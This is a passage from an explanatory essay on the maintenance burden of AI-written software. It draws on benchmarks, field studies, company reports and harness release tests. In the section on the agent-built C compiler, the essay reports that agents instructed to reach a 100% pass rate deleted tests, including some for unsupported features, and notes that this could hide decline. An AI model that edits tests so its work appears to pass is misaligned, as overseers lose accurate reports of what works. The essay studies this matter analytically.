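Under law II, complexity grows unless work is done to maintain or reduce it, so it matters whether the agents had any reason to do that work. In the main SlopCodeBench runs they had none, since their instructions were to write a program that met the specification, followed by "That is all you need to do."

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts that asked for better code. One listed bad habits to avoid, such as heavy nesting and very large functions. The other had the agent plan first, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor. They tested both on three OpenAI models and found that the code started out cleaner but still got worse at about the same rate, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The exception was GPT 5.4 with the list of bad habits, whose code improved over time.

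The reported initial improvement is up to a third in the paper's abstract, up to 62.3% for erosion in a summary of the results, and 57.6% in the detailed results. The published averages support the last figure. With the list of bad habits, GPT 5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, or by 57%, and its verbosity fell by about a third. These averages cover whole runs, not just the first checkpoint. The prompts raised costs by about 12%, and the agents fully passed slightly fewer checkpoints.

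The wording of the prompts may explain why the decline continued. Advice about style affects all new code, including the first version, so the program starts at a better level. But at later checkpoints, the prompt that listed bad habits also told the agent to "focus only on adding in the new features", which discourages it from reopening old functions even as new branches accumulate in them. The continued decline is more telling under the planning prompt, which did ask for refactoring. However, no run included a turn only for cleanup, and neither prompt identified the functions that had grown too complex. The benchmark was therefore only a weak test of law II's condition that complexity grows unless work is done to maintain or reduce it.

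Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) came much closer in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*. They ran four newer models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (released in September 2026) and GLM-5.3 Flash (released in August 2026), on 35 SlopCodeBench problems. In some runs, each time an agent changed its code, a program measured the functions the agent had touched and sent it a list of those with a McCabe score above 6. In other runs, the agent received only a general reminder to write maintainable code, or no message at all.

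The table shows erosion at the end of the problems. The first and last columns are approximate because they come from adding the published differences to the figures for the reminder.

| Model | No message | Reminder only | List of complex functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

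Without a message, these newer models still produced heavily eroded code. Haiku and Luna are not their makers' strongest models, so the best current ones may do better. With the list, average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. A reminder was almost enough to keep erosion low for Haiku but did little for Luna.

Much of this improvement came from splitting functions, as in the example with function A. Chapados and colleagues tested this by merging small functions back into the code that used them, both in the runs with the list and in the runs with only the reminder. For three of the models, 8 to 18% of the difference in erosion then remained. But the total number of branches in these models' programs had also fallen by 14 to 21%, so the agents had simplified some of the code as well. Splitting can also be useful. In a manual review of 20 large reductions, 17 involved dividing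 the code into sensible parts with clear names.

The clean-up work fitted into the same token budget as the other runs. When agents received the list together with a report on untested code, the share of hidden tests they passed did not detectably change for any model, though one combined analysis suggests a small loss. This is evidence against the premise that upkeep must take a growing share of an AI's effort, but it doesn't refute it, because the problems had at most eight checkpoints and nobody measured how much of the work went into cleaning up. Chapados and colleagues also did not test whether the simpler code made later changes require less work. They propose a new benchmark with long sequences of changes to test this.

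### Agents in real projects

The best evidence that AI-written complexity slows later work comes from *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025). The study compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, by March 2025 to 1,380 similar projects that had not.

In the first month, developers in the adopting projects added three to five times as many lines as expected, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from automatic code checks rose by 30% and total complexity by 42%, and these increases lasted. Much of this came from the projects having more code. In a second model that accounted for project size, adoption raised complexity by only about 9%.

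He and colleagues also estimated how complexity affects later output. They write that doubling a project's complexity cuts the number of lines added in the next month by 64.5%, but the coefficient they publish, −0.718, gives a smaller effect if both quantities are on a logarithmic scale:

2^(−0.718) ≈ 0.61

That is a cut of about 39%. A 42% rise in complexity would then reduce output by about 22%. This reduction is substantial, but in the same model Cursor raises output to 2.8 times its previous level, so complexity can't explain the loss of the whole gain. He and colleagues suspect that many developers became frustrated and stopped using the tool.

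Lines added are also a poor measure of useful work, because an agent that writes verbose code looks faster. The study mostly reflects the agents of late 2024 and early 2025, which were much weaker than current ones.

*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in 50 long-lived Java and Python projects. The study compared versions from 2021, 2024 and 2026, and all the projects showed signs of agent use by 2026. Complexity, bugs and security problems did not change consistently, and the 2026 versions had a lower density of "code smells", patterns that often indicate poor design. The study had no comparison group, and an old project may contain only a little agent-written code. But the result is evidence against the idea that code quality collapses soon after a project starts using agents.

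### How long agent-written code survives

Another possible sign of a burden is how soon developers or agents have to change agent-written code after a project accepts it. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 pull requests (proposed changes that maintainers can accept or reject) in 215 open-source projects.

Agent-written lines were not changed sooner than human-written ones. When every pull request counted equally, an agent's line was 17% less likely to change at any given moment than a human's line in the same project. The difference was not statistically significant when lines were weighted equally instead, which let a few huge pull requests dominate the result.

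The same three researchers then tested how much such results depend on method by running 88 versions of the analysis in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). For agents that work under close human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, the code tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, a more autonomous agent, the result depended on the statistical method. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 versions found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code when they treated every line as independent, but only 3 did after allowing for similarities between lines in the same project. Comparisons within projects found no difference.

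A line of code may survive because it is good, because nobody uses it, or because nobody dares to change it. The reasons for changes are more informative than survival, and the evidence on them is less favourable to agents. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked 182 projects for about a year and found that agent-written and human-written lines changed at similar overall rates. But corrections, mostly bug fixes, changed agent-written lines at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the humans'.

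Xia and Miller also found signs that the burden accumulates. When the share of agent-written code in a project was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a correction were about 8% higher. This is some of the most direct field evidence for a growing burden, though they measured the number of corrections, not the effort involved. Part of the increase may also arise because projects use agents more during busy periods, which produce more bugs anyway.

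The finding about corrections is uncertain. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the result depended on which changes they counted as bug fixes. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which followed 37,623 pull requests for 90 days, found that none of five commercial agents created more maintenance per line than human contributors. The differences between agents were larger. Projects reversed Codex's changes half as often as human changes, and Devin's 1.3 times as often.

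Human review may account for some of the variation between projects. In Xia and Miller's data, agent-written code needed about 6% more maintenance, relative to human code, for every 10-point rise in the share of pull requests that a project accepted without review. But projects that review more probably differ in other ways, and the six project characteristics in the model together explained only 6% of the variation.

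## Large codebases that AI writes and maintains

In most of the open-source projects just described, agents wrote only part of the code. Some companies now have AI write nearly all of it. Each repair or clean-up then takes less work, but code that may need repair accumulates much faster than when people wrote it.

### Anthropic's own figures

Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code, Claude wrote a few percent of the code the company merged. By May 2026 the share was above 80%. Infobae reported in October 2026, citing a securities filing, that the share was above 90% in September.

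The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because line counts don't measure quality. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people in its research teams, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the newest Claude model as without AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. If both numbers are roughly right, each unit of useful work now brings about twice as many lines to maintain, though the comparison is loose because the poll and the line count cover different people and periods. According to the filing, as reported by Infobae, code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, so the effort needed to maintain each line would have to fall very quickly for upkeep to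 keep pace.

Claude made 800 fixes in April 2026 that the supervising engineer estimated at four years of human work, or a little over one working day per fix. Anthropic gives them as an example of work that would not have happened without Claude, such as long-deferred clean-up. In another case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours, which Anthropic says would normally take two or three days. Anthropic chose to publish these successes about its own product, and they don't measure how often Claude's code causes such problems.

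Anthropic's staff don't fully agree about the quality of AI-written code. Many think it was worse than their colleagues' code in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by mid-2026. One employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Staff judged the code by whether another engineer could understand it and build on it. That is close to what Eick et al. meant by decay, but nobody measured how much effort later changes took.

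Claude also reviews every proposed change before it enters the codebase. When Anthropic ran this review on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. With an eightfold rise in code, the same number of serious bugs per thousand lines, and a reviewer that stopped a third of them, about 5.3 times as many (8 × 2/3) would still get through. To keep the number level, the reviewer would have to catch seven out of eight, or Claude would have to write fewer bugs per line. There is some sign of improvement, since staff have had to correct Claude less and less often over the past year.

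### Two projects that agents built from nothing

In August 2025, a team at OpenAI began building a product with a rule that no person would write any of the code. Ryan Lopopolo, a member of the team, described the work in a February 2026 post called *Harness Engineering*, which is separate from the study of eleven coding agents with the same title. After five months, OpenAI's agent Codex had written about a million lines, and hundreds of people inside the company had used the product.

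The code deteriorated because Codex copies the patterns it finds in existing code, including the bad ones, so a single poor solution tended to spread. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but the code grew too fast for this to work for long.

They then wrote down rules that a program could check, such as that code should use shared tools instead of its own copies. Background agents regularly scan for violations and propose small refactorings, most of which a person can approve in under a minute. Other automatic checks limit file size and keep dependencies between layers running in one direction, much like the check Microsoft's team used on Windows.

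The 20% figure matches the lower end of what Meta asks its teams to spend on improving code and tools, but it covers only the engineers' time. People spent much less time on clean-up after the background agents took over. Lopopolo gives no figure for the agents' part, so clean-up's share of the total effort may have fallen, stayed the same or grown.

Lopopolo reports that the team merged an average of 3.5 changes per engineer per day, and that this rate rose as the team grew from three engineers to seven. A rapidly growing maintenance burden should have lowered the rate. However, OpenAI's models also improved during those months, and the count doesn't measure how large or useful the changes were. Lopopolo writes that nobody knows yet how coherent a codebase written by AI will remain over years.

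EvoX Genesis allows a closer look at effort because its makers published the cost of each phase. The system runs many short-lived agents on one codebase. Each starts from the latest accepted version, and a supervising agent decides whether to accept its changes. In August 2026, Huang, Liang and colleagues used it to build a C compiler, as described in *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (2026). They started from an almost empty folder and used a cheap Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. After 1,019 agent sessions over 123 hours, the compiler had 219,676 lines of Rust, and the model bill was $44.38.

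The work had two phases. The lines in this table include tests and documentation, and the last two rows follow from the published totals.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 164 | 502 |
| Net lines added | 113,780 | 135,209 |
| Cost of the model | $13.57 | $30.80 |
| Net lines per agent-hour | 694 | 269 |
| Cost per 1,000 net lines | $0.12 | $0.23 |

The agents added 61% fewer lines per hour in the second phase. A growing burden could explain this drop, but so could the work plan. The agents set up the compiler in the first phase and optimised it in the second, and an agent can spend hours on an optimisation or repair that adds three lines.

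Huang and colleagues also sorted most of the agents' hours by type. Integration and validation took 57 of 541 hours, or 11%. Agents also repaired and restructured code during the hours listed under the compiler's parts, so the 11% doesn't measure the total share of upkeep.

At least some of the repairs lasted. The compiler initially handled 61 of 100 randomly generated C programs correctly. After repairs it handled 93, and a later version still handled those 93. The other seven timed out even with Clang, an established compiler.

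In another project, agents worked on a renderer for 3D graphics on web pages. Between two versions, they fixed 39 failing pages in one set of tests and broke five that had worked. The rate of new faults, which helps set the limit on growth in Belady and Lehman's model, seems to have been small here. If every eight repairs cause about one new fault, clearing 100 faults takes around 115 repairs, including repairs to the new faults.

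The agents could also change the tests, which makes some of the scores hard to trust. In one experiment, two models continued work on the same compiler, with instructions to reach a 100% pass rate. DeepSeek's final version passed all 1,820 of its tests, but the original set had 1,870. Some tests were reasonable to remove, such as those for a different type of processor, and an audit found that the testing program had wrongly failed 190 correct results. But other removed tests covered features that the compiler didn't support. An AI that maintains both its code and its tests could hide a growing burden by testing less.

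Genesis also had favourable conditions. Compilers are close to S-type, ready-made tests exist for C, and no users were asking for new features. Huang and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

### What rewrites cost now

Hanson objects to replacing an old program partly because it keeps changing while the team builds the new one. AI can make that period very short. Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Sumner (2026) writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that a small team would have needed a year to move the code to Rust and would have had to stop fixing bugs and adding features during that time. Claude completed the move in 11 days in May 2026.

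The port was a response to a maintenance burden. Bun kept having memory faults, such as using memory after releasing it, and the team had to fix them one at a time. Rust's compiler rejects many of these faults before the program runs.

Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448, while other instances of Claude checked each change for errors. Agents sharing the same copy of the code began to undo each other's work, and Sumner had to forbid the commands that caused this. The first full draft did not compile. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Claude needed about 12 hours to fix some 1,600 compiler errors. The agents then worked through Bun's tests, which make a million checks and could run on the Rust version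 because they don't depend on the language Bun is written in.

At Anthropic's normal prices the work would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per original line. Claude Code has used the new version since June. It starts 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Other developers were less impressed. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, pointed out that by 27 July Bun had gone 11 weeks without an official release, after years of releasing almost every month. The number of open changes proposed by Bun's bot had also risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Many of these may be trivial, but someone has to review or discard them. The $165,000 covers only the model's work before the merge, not the work of clearing this backlog or the servers that run the tests.

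The port also kept Bun's old structure. Sumner wanted the Rust code to closely resemble the Zig code so that the team could still maintain it, and left most of the refactoring for later. The port removed a whole class of faults but probably little of the complexity that had built up over five years. A rewrite from a new design would remove more complexity but would be harder to check against the old program.

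*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a similar port of the software that runs GitHub's coding agent. The port produced 800,000 lines of Rust, and GitHub could not have afforded it before agents. Huang and colleagues' system rewrote 13 modules of MESA, a program for simulating stars, for $10.64. The code shrank from 139,414 lines of Fortran to 67,374 lines of Rust, not counting the new tests. The two versions' results agreed to within about three parts in a billion on six test calculations. The Rust code is shorter partly because two of its modules cover only selected functions of the originals. One of these modules went from 25,817 lines to 1,426.

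Checking a rewrite can take far longer than producing it. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes how the company replaced the service that connects customers' programs to Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. Months of verification followed, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026). Users of a live service often rely on unintended behavior that no test covers, and nobody can fully specify what counts as correct. Anthropic solved this by treating the old service's behavior as correct. Teams of agents looked for differences between the two versions and fixed them. The new version uses 70% less processor time.

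If the checking took twelve weeks, an AI that wrote the code instantly would have shortened the project only from thirteen weeks to twelve. Rewrites that take little effort can limit the damage from software rot, but the effort of checking must be counted too. Comparing old and new versions also works only when the aim is to keep the behaviour the same. It doesn't show whether a new feature does what users wanted.

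### A proof that agents could safely shorten

Another huge piece of AI-written code was far easier to check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In the announcement, Alpöge expected others to simplify it, "likely immediately". Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original.

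*刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, explains how Sernau's team and Claude shortened the proof. Volunteers had already tried to delete everything that the final theorem didn't use, but that would have saved only about 8%, and their reduced version never compiled. Sernau's team and Claude, which wrote all the code, instead replaced the defined terms with their full definitions, turning the proof into one long chain of steps. They simplified this chain and then grouped the steps into new definitions. Some parts needed different mathematics, including a new argument that removed the need for all the material on Vandiver's conjecture, another problem in number theory.

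Flattening helps because redundancy can be hard to see when it is spread across files. One file might prove a fact for even numbers, another might prove it for odd numbers, and a third might combine the two, even though one short argument covers every number. Each file looks necessary by itself. Lemire says modules keep large programs manageable, but here the boundaries between modules made it harder to see what could be removed.

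The team could risk such drastic changes because the goal was short and fixed. Lean would reject any rearranged proof whose steps did not lead to the stated theorem, so a bad simplification could not go unnoticed and cause trouble months later. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked the result independently. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the short version proves exactly the same five theorems as the original and that six different checking programs accepted it.

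The original proof was this long from its first release, so it is not an example of decay through repeated change. Nobody had to adapt it to new demands, which makes it an almost pure S-type case. It does show how much unnecessary complexity AI-written code can contain, and how quickly AI can remove it under the right conditions, which may not include a large budget. An outside developer told QbitAI's readers that one OpenAI agent on a $100 plan had covered about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines.

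Very little of an AI's own software has an exact checker. A harness has to help people with loosely described tasks, and training code should produce a better model, but nobody can define "better" precisely. Programmers use tests instead, but tests cover only examples. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so a million tests leave nearly all of them untried. An agent that simplifies the function may make it fail on an untested input without anyone noticing.

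Even exact checking needs care. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had to establish: that experts had vetted the statement, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that the proof was valid. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that people often skip such checks when they announce AI-written proofs.

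The checkers are software too, so they need upkeep. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's central checking program and its rivals during 2026, when AI became very good at finding them. Breitner responded with a new checker that has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The upkeep is manageable because a checker is tiny compared with the proofs it handles.

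A correct proof can also be hard to build on. Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines, and Anthropic notes that it is not yet in a form suitable for Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics. Sernau's team released a second edition of the Riemann proof for human readers, which has 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact edition. The checker guarantees that a proof is valid, but people still have to judge whether anyone can understand and extend it.

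### Evidence from overall AI progress

AI models improved faster in 2026, which suggests that AI-written code is not seriously slowing the laboratories down. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, up from a rate of every seven months earlier. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and its best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the previous record by five points, ahead of the earlier trend.

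Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, improved even more sharply. The evaluation group METR calculated from data OpenAI released in November 2026 that the company's loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025.

These results rule out a maintenance burden heavy enough to have halted progress so far. A lighter burden could still exist, because the effort going into AI research grew over the same period, and enough extra effort can offset a rise in the share spent on maintenance.

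Progress also depends on computing power, data and new ideas, none of which is a good indicator of the state of the code. A laboratory can train an excellent model with tangled software if it has enough agents to keep that software running. A clean codebase would not help much if the researchers ran out of good ideas.

METR researchers who modelled how AI speeds up AI research call the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the process. They would like AI laboratories to publish more data. The most useful figures on the maintenance burden would be the share of agents' computing time spent on fixes and clean-up each month, and the effort the same model needs to make comparable changes as the codebase ages.

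## Thirty-five releases of one coding agent's harness

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, with the same language model each time. The study covers a single harness, and nobody has done a similar test of how well one unchanging model works with a laboratory's whole codebase as the code ages.

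Companies usually change their models and harnesses over the same months, so it is hard to tell which change had which effect. Users tend to blame the model when an agent gets worse after an update, and a stronger model may improve an agent even though its harness has got worse. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on their own server so that nobody could alter it during the experiment. Any difference between releases then came from the software around the model or from chance.

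Each of the 35 releases attempted the same 50 tasks twice, making 3,500 runs of up to ten minutes each. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. An agent solves a task if its fix passes all the project's tests.

### Flat success and rising costs

The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, with a range of 23% to 39%. One of the earliest, version 0.0.14, reached 39%. The correlation between release order and success was 0.208, where 1 would mean that every release beat the one before. With no real trend, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about 23% of the time (p = 0.231). So the study found no significant improvement, but 35 releases are too few to rule one out. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5.

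Chance probably explains much of the change in scores from one release to the next. The two attempts at a task had different outcomes 12.3% of the time, which implies a variance of about 0.06 for a single attempt. A release's average over 100 attempts therefore has a standard error of √(0.06/100), or about 2.5 percentage points. With 35 identical releases, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 10 points, compared with the 16 points observed.

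The rise in token use is much clearer. The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per task and the latest ones about 668,000, which is 71% more, though Ben Sghaier and colleagues call this "nearly double". The correlation between release order and tokens was 0.743. Tool calls also tended to rise, and ranged from 6.9 to 14.3 per task.

Part of the reason is that a harness sends the model the whole conversation again on every turn. If the opening request has P tokens, each turn adds h more, and the agent takes n turns, the model reads roughly

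nP + hn(n − 1)/2

tokens. Between the first five releases and the last five, the opening request grew by 8% and the number of turns by 18%. That raises the first term by 27% and the second by about 40%, so the full increase of 71% probably had other causes too, such as longer output from tools. Failed attempts also used 2.7 times as many tokens as successful ones. Later releases may have cost more partly because they let the model keep working on bugs that it couldn't fix.

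### A regression that passed every check

Version 0.1.5 of Qwen Code came out one day after version 0.1.4. Both solved 26% of the tasks, but the newer version used 52% more tokens per task (329,900 instead of 216,600) and 45% more tool calls. The paper's discussion section gives the rise in tokens as 139%, which doesn't match its own averages.

Two of the six pull requests in that release affected the agent's behaviour. One rewrote the agent's tools for searching code, and the other changed how the harness presents tool output to the model. Both passed every automated check.

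Qwen Code has more than 300 automated tests, but they only check that its parts work. None has the agent solve a set of typical tasks or sets a limit on tokens. Ben Sghaier and colleagues suspect that the expense of such tests deters developers. At the rate of the latest releases, running the 50 tasks twice takes about 67 million tokens. Doing that for each of the project's 20 or so daily commits would take 1.3 billion tokens a day, though testing only the stable releases would take far less. Such a test would easily detect a 52% rise in token use, but noise could hide a three-point fall in the success rate.

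Some developers do test behaviour. According to *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026), Google's Gemini CLI has tests for whether the agent chooses the right sequence of tools. But most testing of AI agents still consists of conventional checks.

Testing the agent's behaviour doesn't catch everything either. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made the company's coding agent worse in March and April 2026. One was a deliberate trade-off in which Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster. It reversed the change when users complained.

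Another was a bug in how the harness cleared the model's old reasoning. It was supposed to do this once, when a user returned to a conversation after more than an hour. Instead it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The bug got past code review, several kinds of automated test and the staff's own use of the product, and engineers needed over a week to find it. It involved the model's reasoning feature, the harness, and the service that connects programs to Claude. Lehman's second law suggests that such faults will arise as connections multiply, though a single bug can't show that they are becoming more common. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and the older Opus 4.6 did not, which supports the idea that better models make upkeep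 easier.

The third change was one line in Claude Code's instructions. Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, so Anthropic told it to limit the text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of testing showed no harm, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now runs many evaluations on each model whenever it changes these instructions. This upkeep grows with the number of models and changes.

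OpenAI looked into similar complaints about its agent, Codex, and found no comparable decline. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team evaluated every version of the harness from 0.40 onwards. Performance stayed level, and token use fell by about 10% after developers improved the tool that edits files. The team also removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) and was removing 80 more. The period was short and OpenAI had some of its best engineers working on the problem, but the results show that a harness can change quickly without getting worse.

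### Which changes went with better results

Ben Sghaier and colleagues compared 22 characteristics of each release with its results. Releases in which new features made up more of the changed code tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.438) but also to use more tokens (0.401). Releases with a larger share of refactoring tended to solve fewer tasks (−0.372). Token use tended to fall when developers deleted more lines than they had for the previous release (−0.351) and to rise when bug fixes made up a larger share of the changes (0.339).

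The refactoring result seems to count against Lehman's advice to spend effort on upkeep, but the study didn't measure whether refactoring made later changes easier.

These correlations are also less reliable than they look, because testing 22 characteristics against one outcome at the usual threshold of 0.05 produces about one significant result by chance. Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe a correction for this, but the p-values printed beside the correlations appear to be uncorrected. Correcting across the 22 characteristics gives p-values of 0.055 for new features, 0.14 for refactoring and 0.37 for deletion, all above that threshold. The strongest correlation with success (0.546) was with the ratio of bug reports to feature requests, which is unlikely to be a cause of better performance.

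Deleting code could still plausibly save tokens, because when developers remove a tool, the model no longer has to process its description on every turn. The study's example is version 0.5.0, for which developers removed five modules with 817 lines, and tokens per task fell from 517,000 to 450,000. But elsewhere the paper gives 561,000 tokens for the same version.

The two components that seemed riskiest were the one that formats requests to the model and interprets its replies, and context management, which decides how much of the conversation the model sees. Success tended to fall when net additions (additions minus deletions) to the first were larger than in the previous release, with a correlation of −0.336, or −0.221 after allowing for the size of the release. Additions to context management went with higher token use. Changes to security and to the add-on system looked safest. This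 pattern makes sense because the two risky components control what the model reads. Anthropic's bug with old reasoning was also a fault in context management.

### Laws I, II and VII

Law I, on continuing change, fits harnesses well. The table covers March 2025 to February 2026, with two older programming tools for comparison.

| Program | Releases per week | Commits per day | Reported issues closed |
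|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 18.0 | 34.2 | 54% |
| Codex | 12.4 | 13.0 | 78% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.3 | 21.0 | 82% |
| Qwen Code | 10.0 | 19.9 | 57% |
| OpenHands CLI | 1.5 | 2.8 | 69% |
| VS Code | 0.8 | 47.9 | 89% |
| GitHub CLI | 0.6 | 4.8 | 82% |

The release rates are somewhat inflated because they include previews and nightly builds. Qwen Code had 288 releases in 201 days, but only about 44 were stable versions, or 1.5 a week.

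Much of the pressure to change a harness comes from the models. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) captured the instructions and tool descriptions that 1,886 releases of five harnesses sent to their models. For the four open-source harnesses, they looked up why developers had changed this text. Of the changes with a stated reason, 34% were meant to correct or steer the model's behaviour and 29% supported a new capability.

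In the Qwen Code experiment, old releases did about as well as new ones. But the tasks and the model stayed the same, so the experiment can't test law I's claim about users' growing dissatisfaction.

The evidence for law II, on increasing complexity, is incomplete. Ben Sghaier and colleagues write that the codebase grew substantially, but they don't publish its total size or any measure of its complexity. The largest change added 14,550 lines. Paixão and colleagues measured the growth of the text sent to the model. Between each harness's first and last releases up to August 2026, the opening request became 7.8 times as long in Codex, 4.5 times in Qwen Code, 2.3 times in Claude Code and 1.4 times in Gemini CLI. In OpenCode it shrank by almost a quarter. Most of Qwen Code's growth came in one release, well after the 35 releases in the experiment, when developers added 65,000 characters of tool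 descriptions.

Across the five harnesses, developers added about 306,000 characters of instructions in whole sentences and removed about 264,000. They explained why they changed the text in only 48% of cases. A maintainer who finds an unexplained instruction may not know whether it still matters or only worked around a fault in an older model. That could well make a harness harder to change, although neither study measured the effort involved.

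The rise in tokens doesn't fill this gap, because it means Qwen Code became more expensive to use, and law II concerns how hard a program is to change. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that bug fixes made up roughly 30% of commits across the harnesses they surveyed. A growing burden should raise that share over time, but they give only the overall figure.

Law VII, on declining quality, gets partial support. Qwen Code's success rate didn't fall significantly, but each task cost more, so quality declined for anyone who pays by the token. The law is mainly about users' satisfaction, though, and a fixed benchmark doesn't account for their rising standards. The share of issues that developers close isn't much better evidence, since a backlog can grow because a program is attracting new users.

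### What the benchmark left out

Between 0.0.10 and 0.10.3, Qwen Code's developers translated its interface into other languages and added new formats for input and output. Neither change helps an agent fix a bug in a Python project. Ben Sghaier and colleagues had to leave out the first eight stable releases because these couldn't connect to a model on a local server. Adding that ability therefore earned Qwen Code no points on the benchmark, although the experiment depended on it.

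*Harness Engineering* gives a more extreme example, Mini-SWE-Agent, which is a harness of about 100 lines. Its reported results on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, though with different models. The larger systems' extra code is mostly for other purposes, such as safety, error recovery and cost control. So even a perfectly maintained harness might show a flat success rate, especially if the model's frozen weights limit what any harness can achieve.

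Keeping the model fixed may also have put later releases at a disadvantage. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code for each new model. If Alibaba does the same with Qwen Code, the later releases may have suited newer models better than the one in the experiment. A stronger model might also cope better with long instructions or make better use of the new features. The ten-minute limit could have hurt later releases too, since they took more turns. The study covers one harness and 50 tasks, only five of which would take a human engineer more than an hour.

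Researchers could test directly for a maintenance burden by applying Pan and colleagues' method twice, starting once from an early version of Qwen Code and once from a late one.

### Harnesses that write themselves

At least one major harness is now written almost entirely by the agent that runs in it. *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying in June 2026 that it was "100% written by Claude Code". People still approve the changes. Ben Sghaier and colleagues give no such figure for Qwen Code.

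In a December 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Cherny reported merging 259 pull requests in 30 days, with 40,000 lines added and 38,000 removed, all written by Claude Code. The code grew by only 2,000 lines, so old code was not just accumulating, but some of the deleted lines may have been only days old. If so, the agent was partly redoing its own recent work. Lichtenberg also reports that Cherny said maintainability became a bottleneck once Claude took over writing and reviewing code. Anthropic now has Claude run automatic routines that keep improving the codebase.

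When an agent maintains its own harness, it uses that harness to make the changes. An agent that needs 71% more tokens for an ordinary task will probably also need more for each edit to its own code, so improving the harness could take more tokens even if its structure is perfectly tidy. Tests of the agent's overall performance would then matter even more, because *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) found that an agent revising a harness is poor at predicting what its edits will break.

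## Agents that rewrite their own program

People still approve the changes that Claude Code makes to itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own program, with benchmark scores replacing the human reviewer. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. Nobody can prove this for a real coding agent, so the Darwin version relies on tests.

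### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

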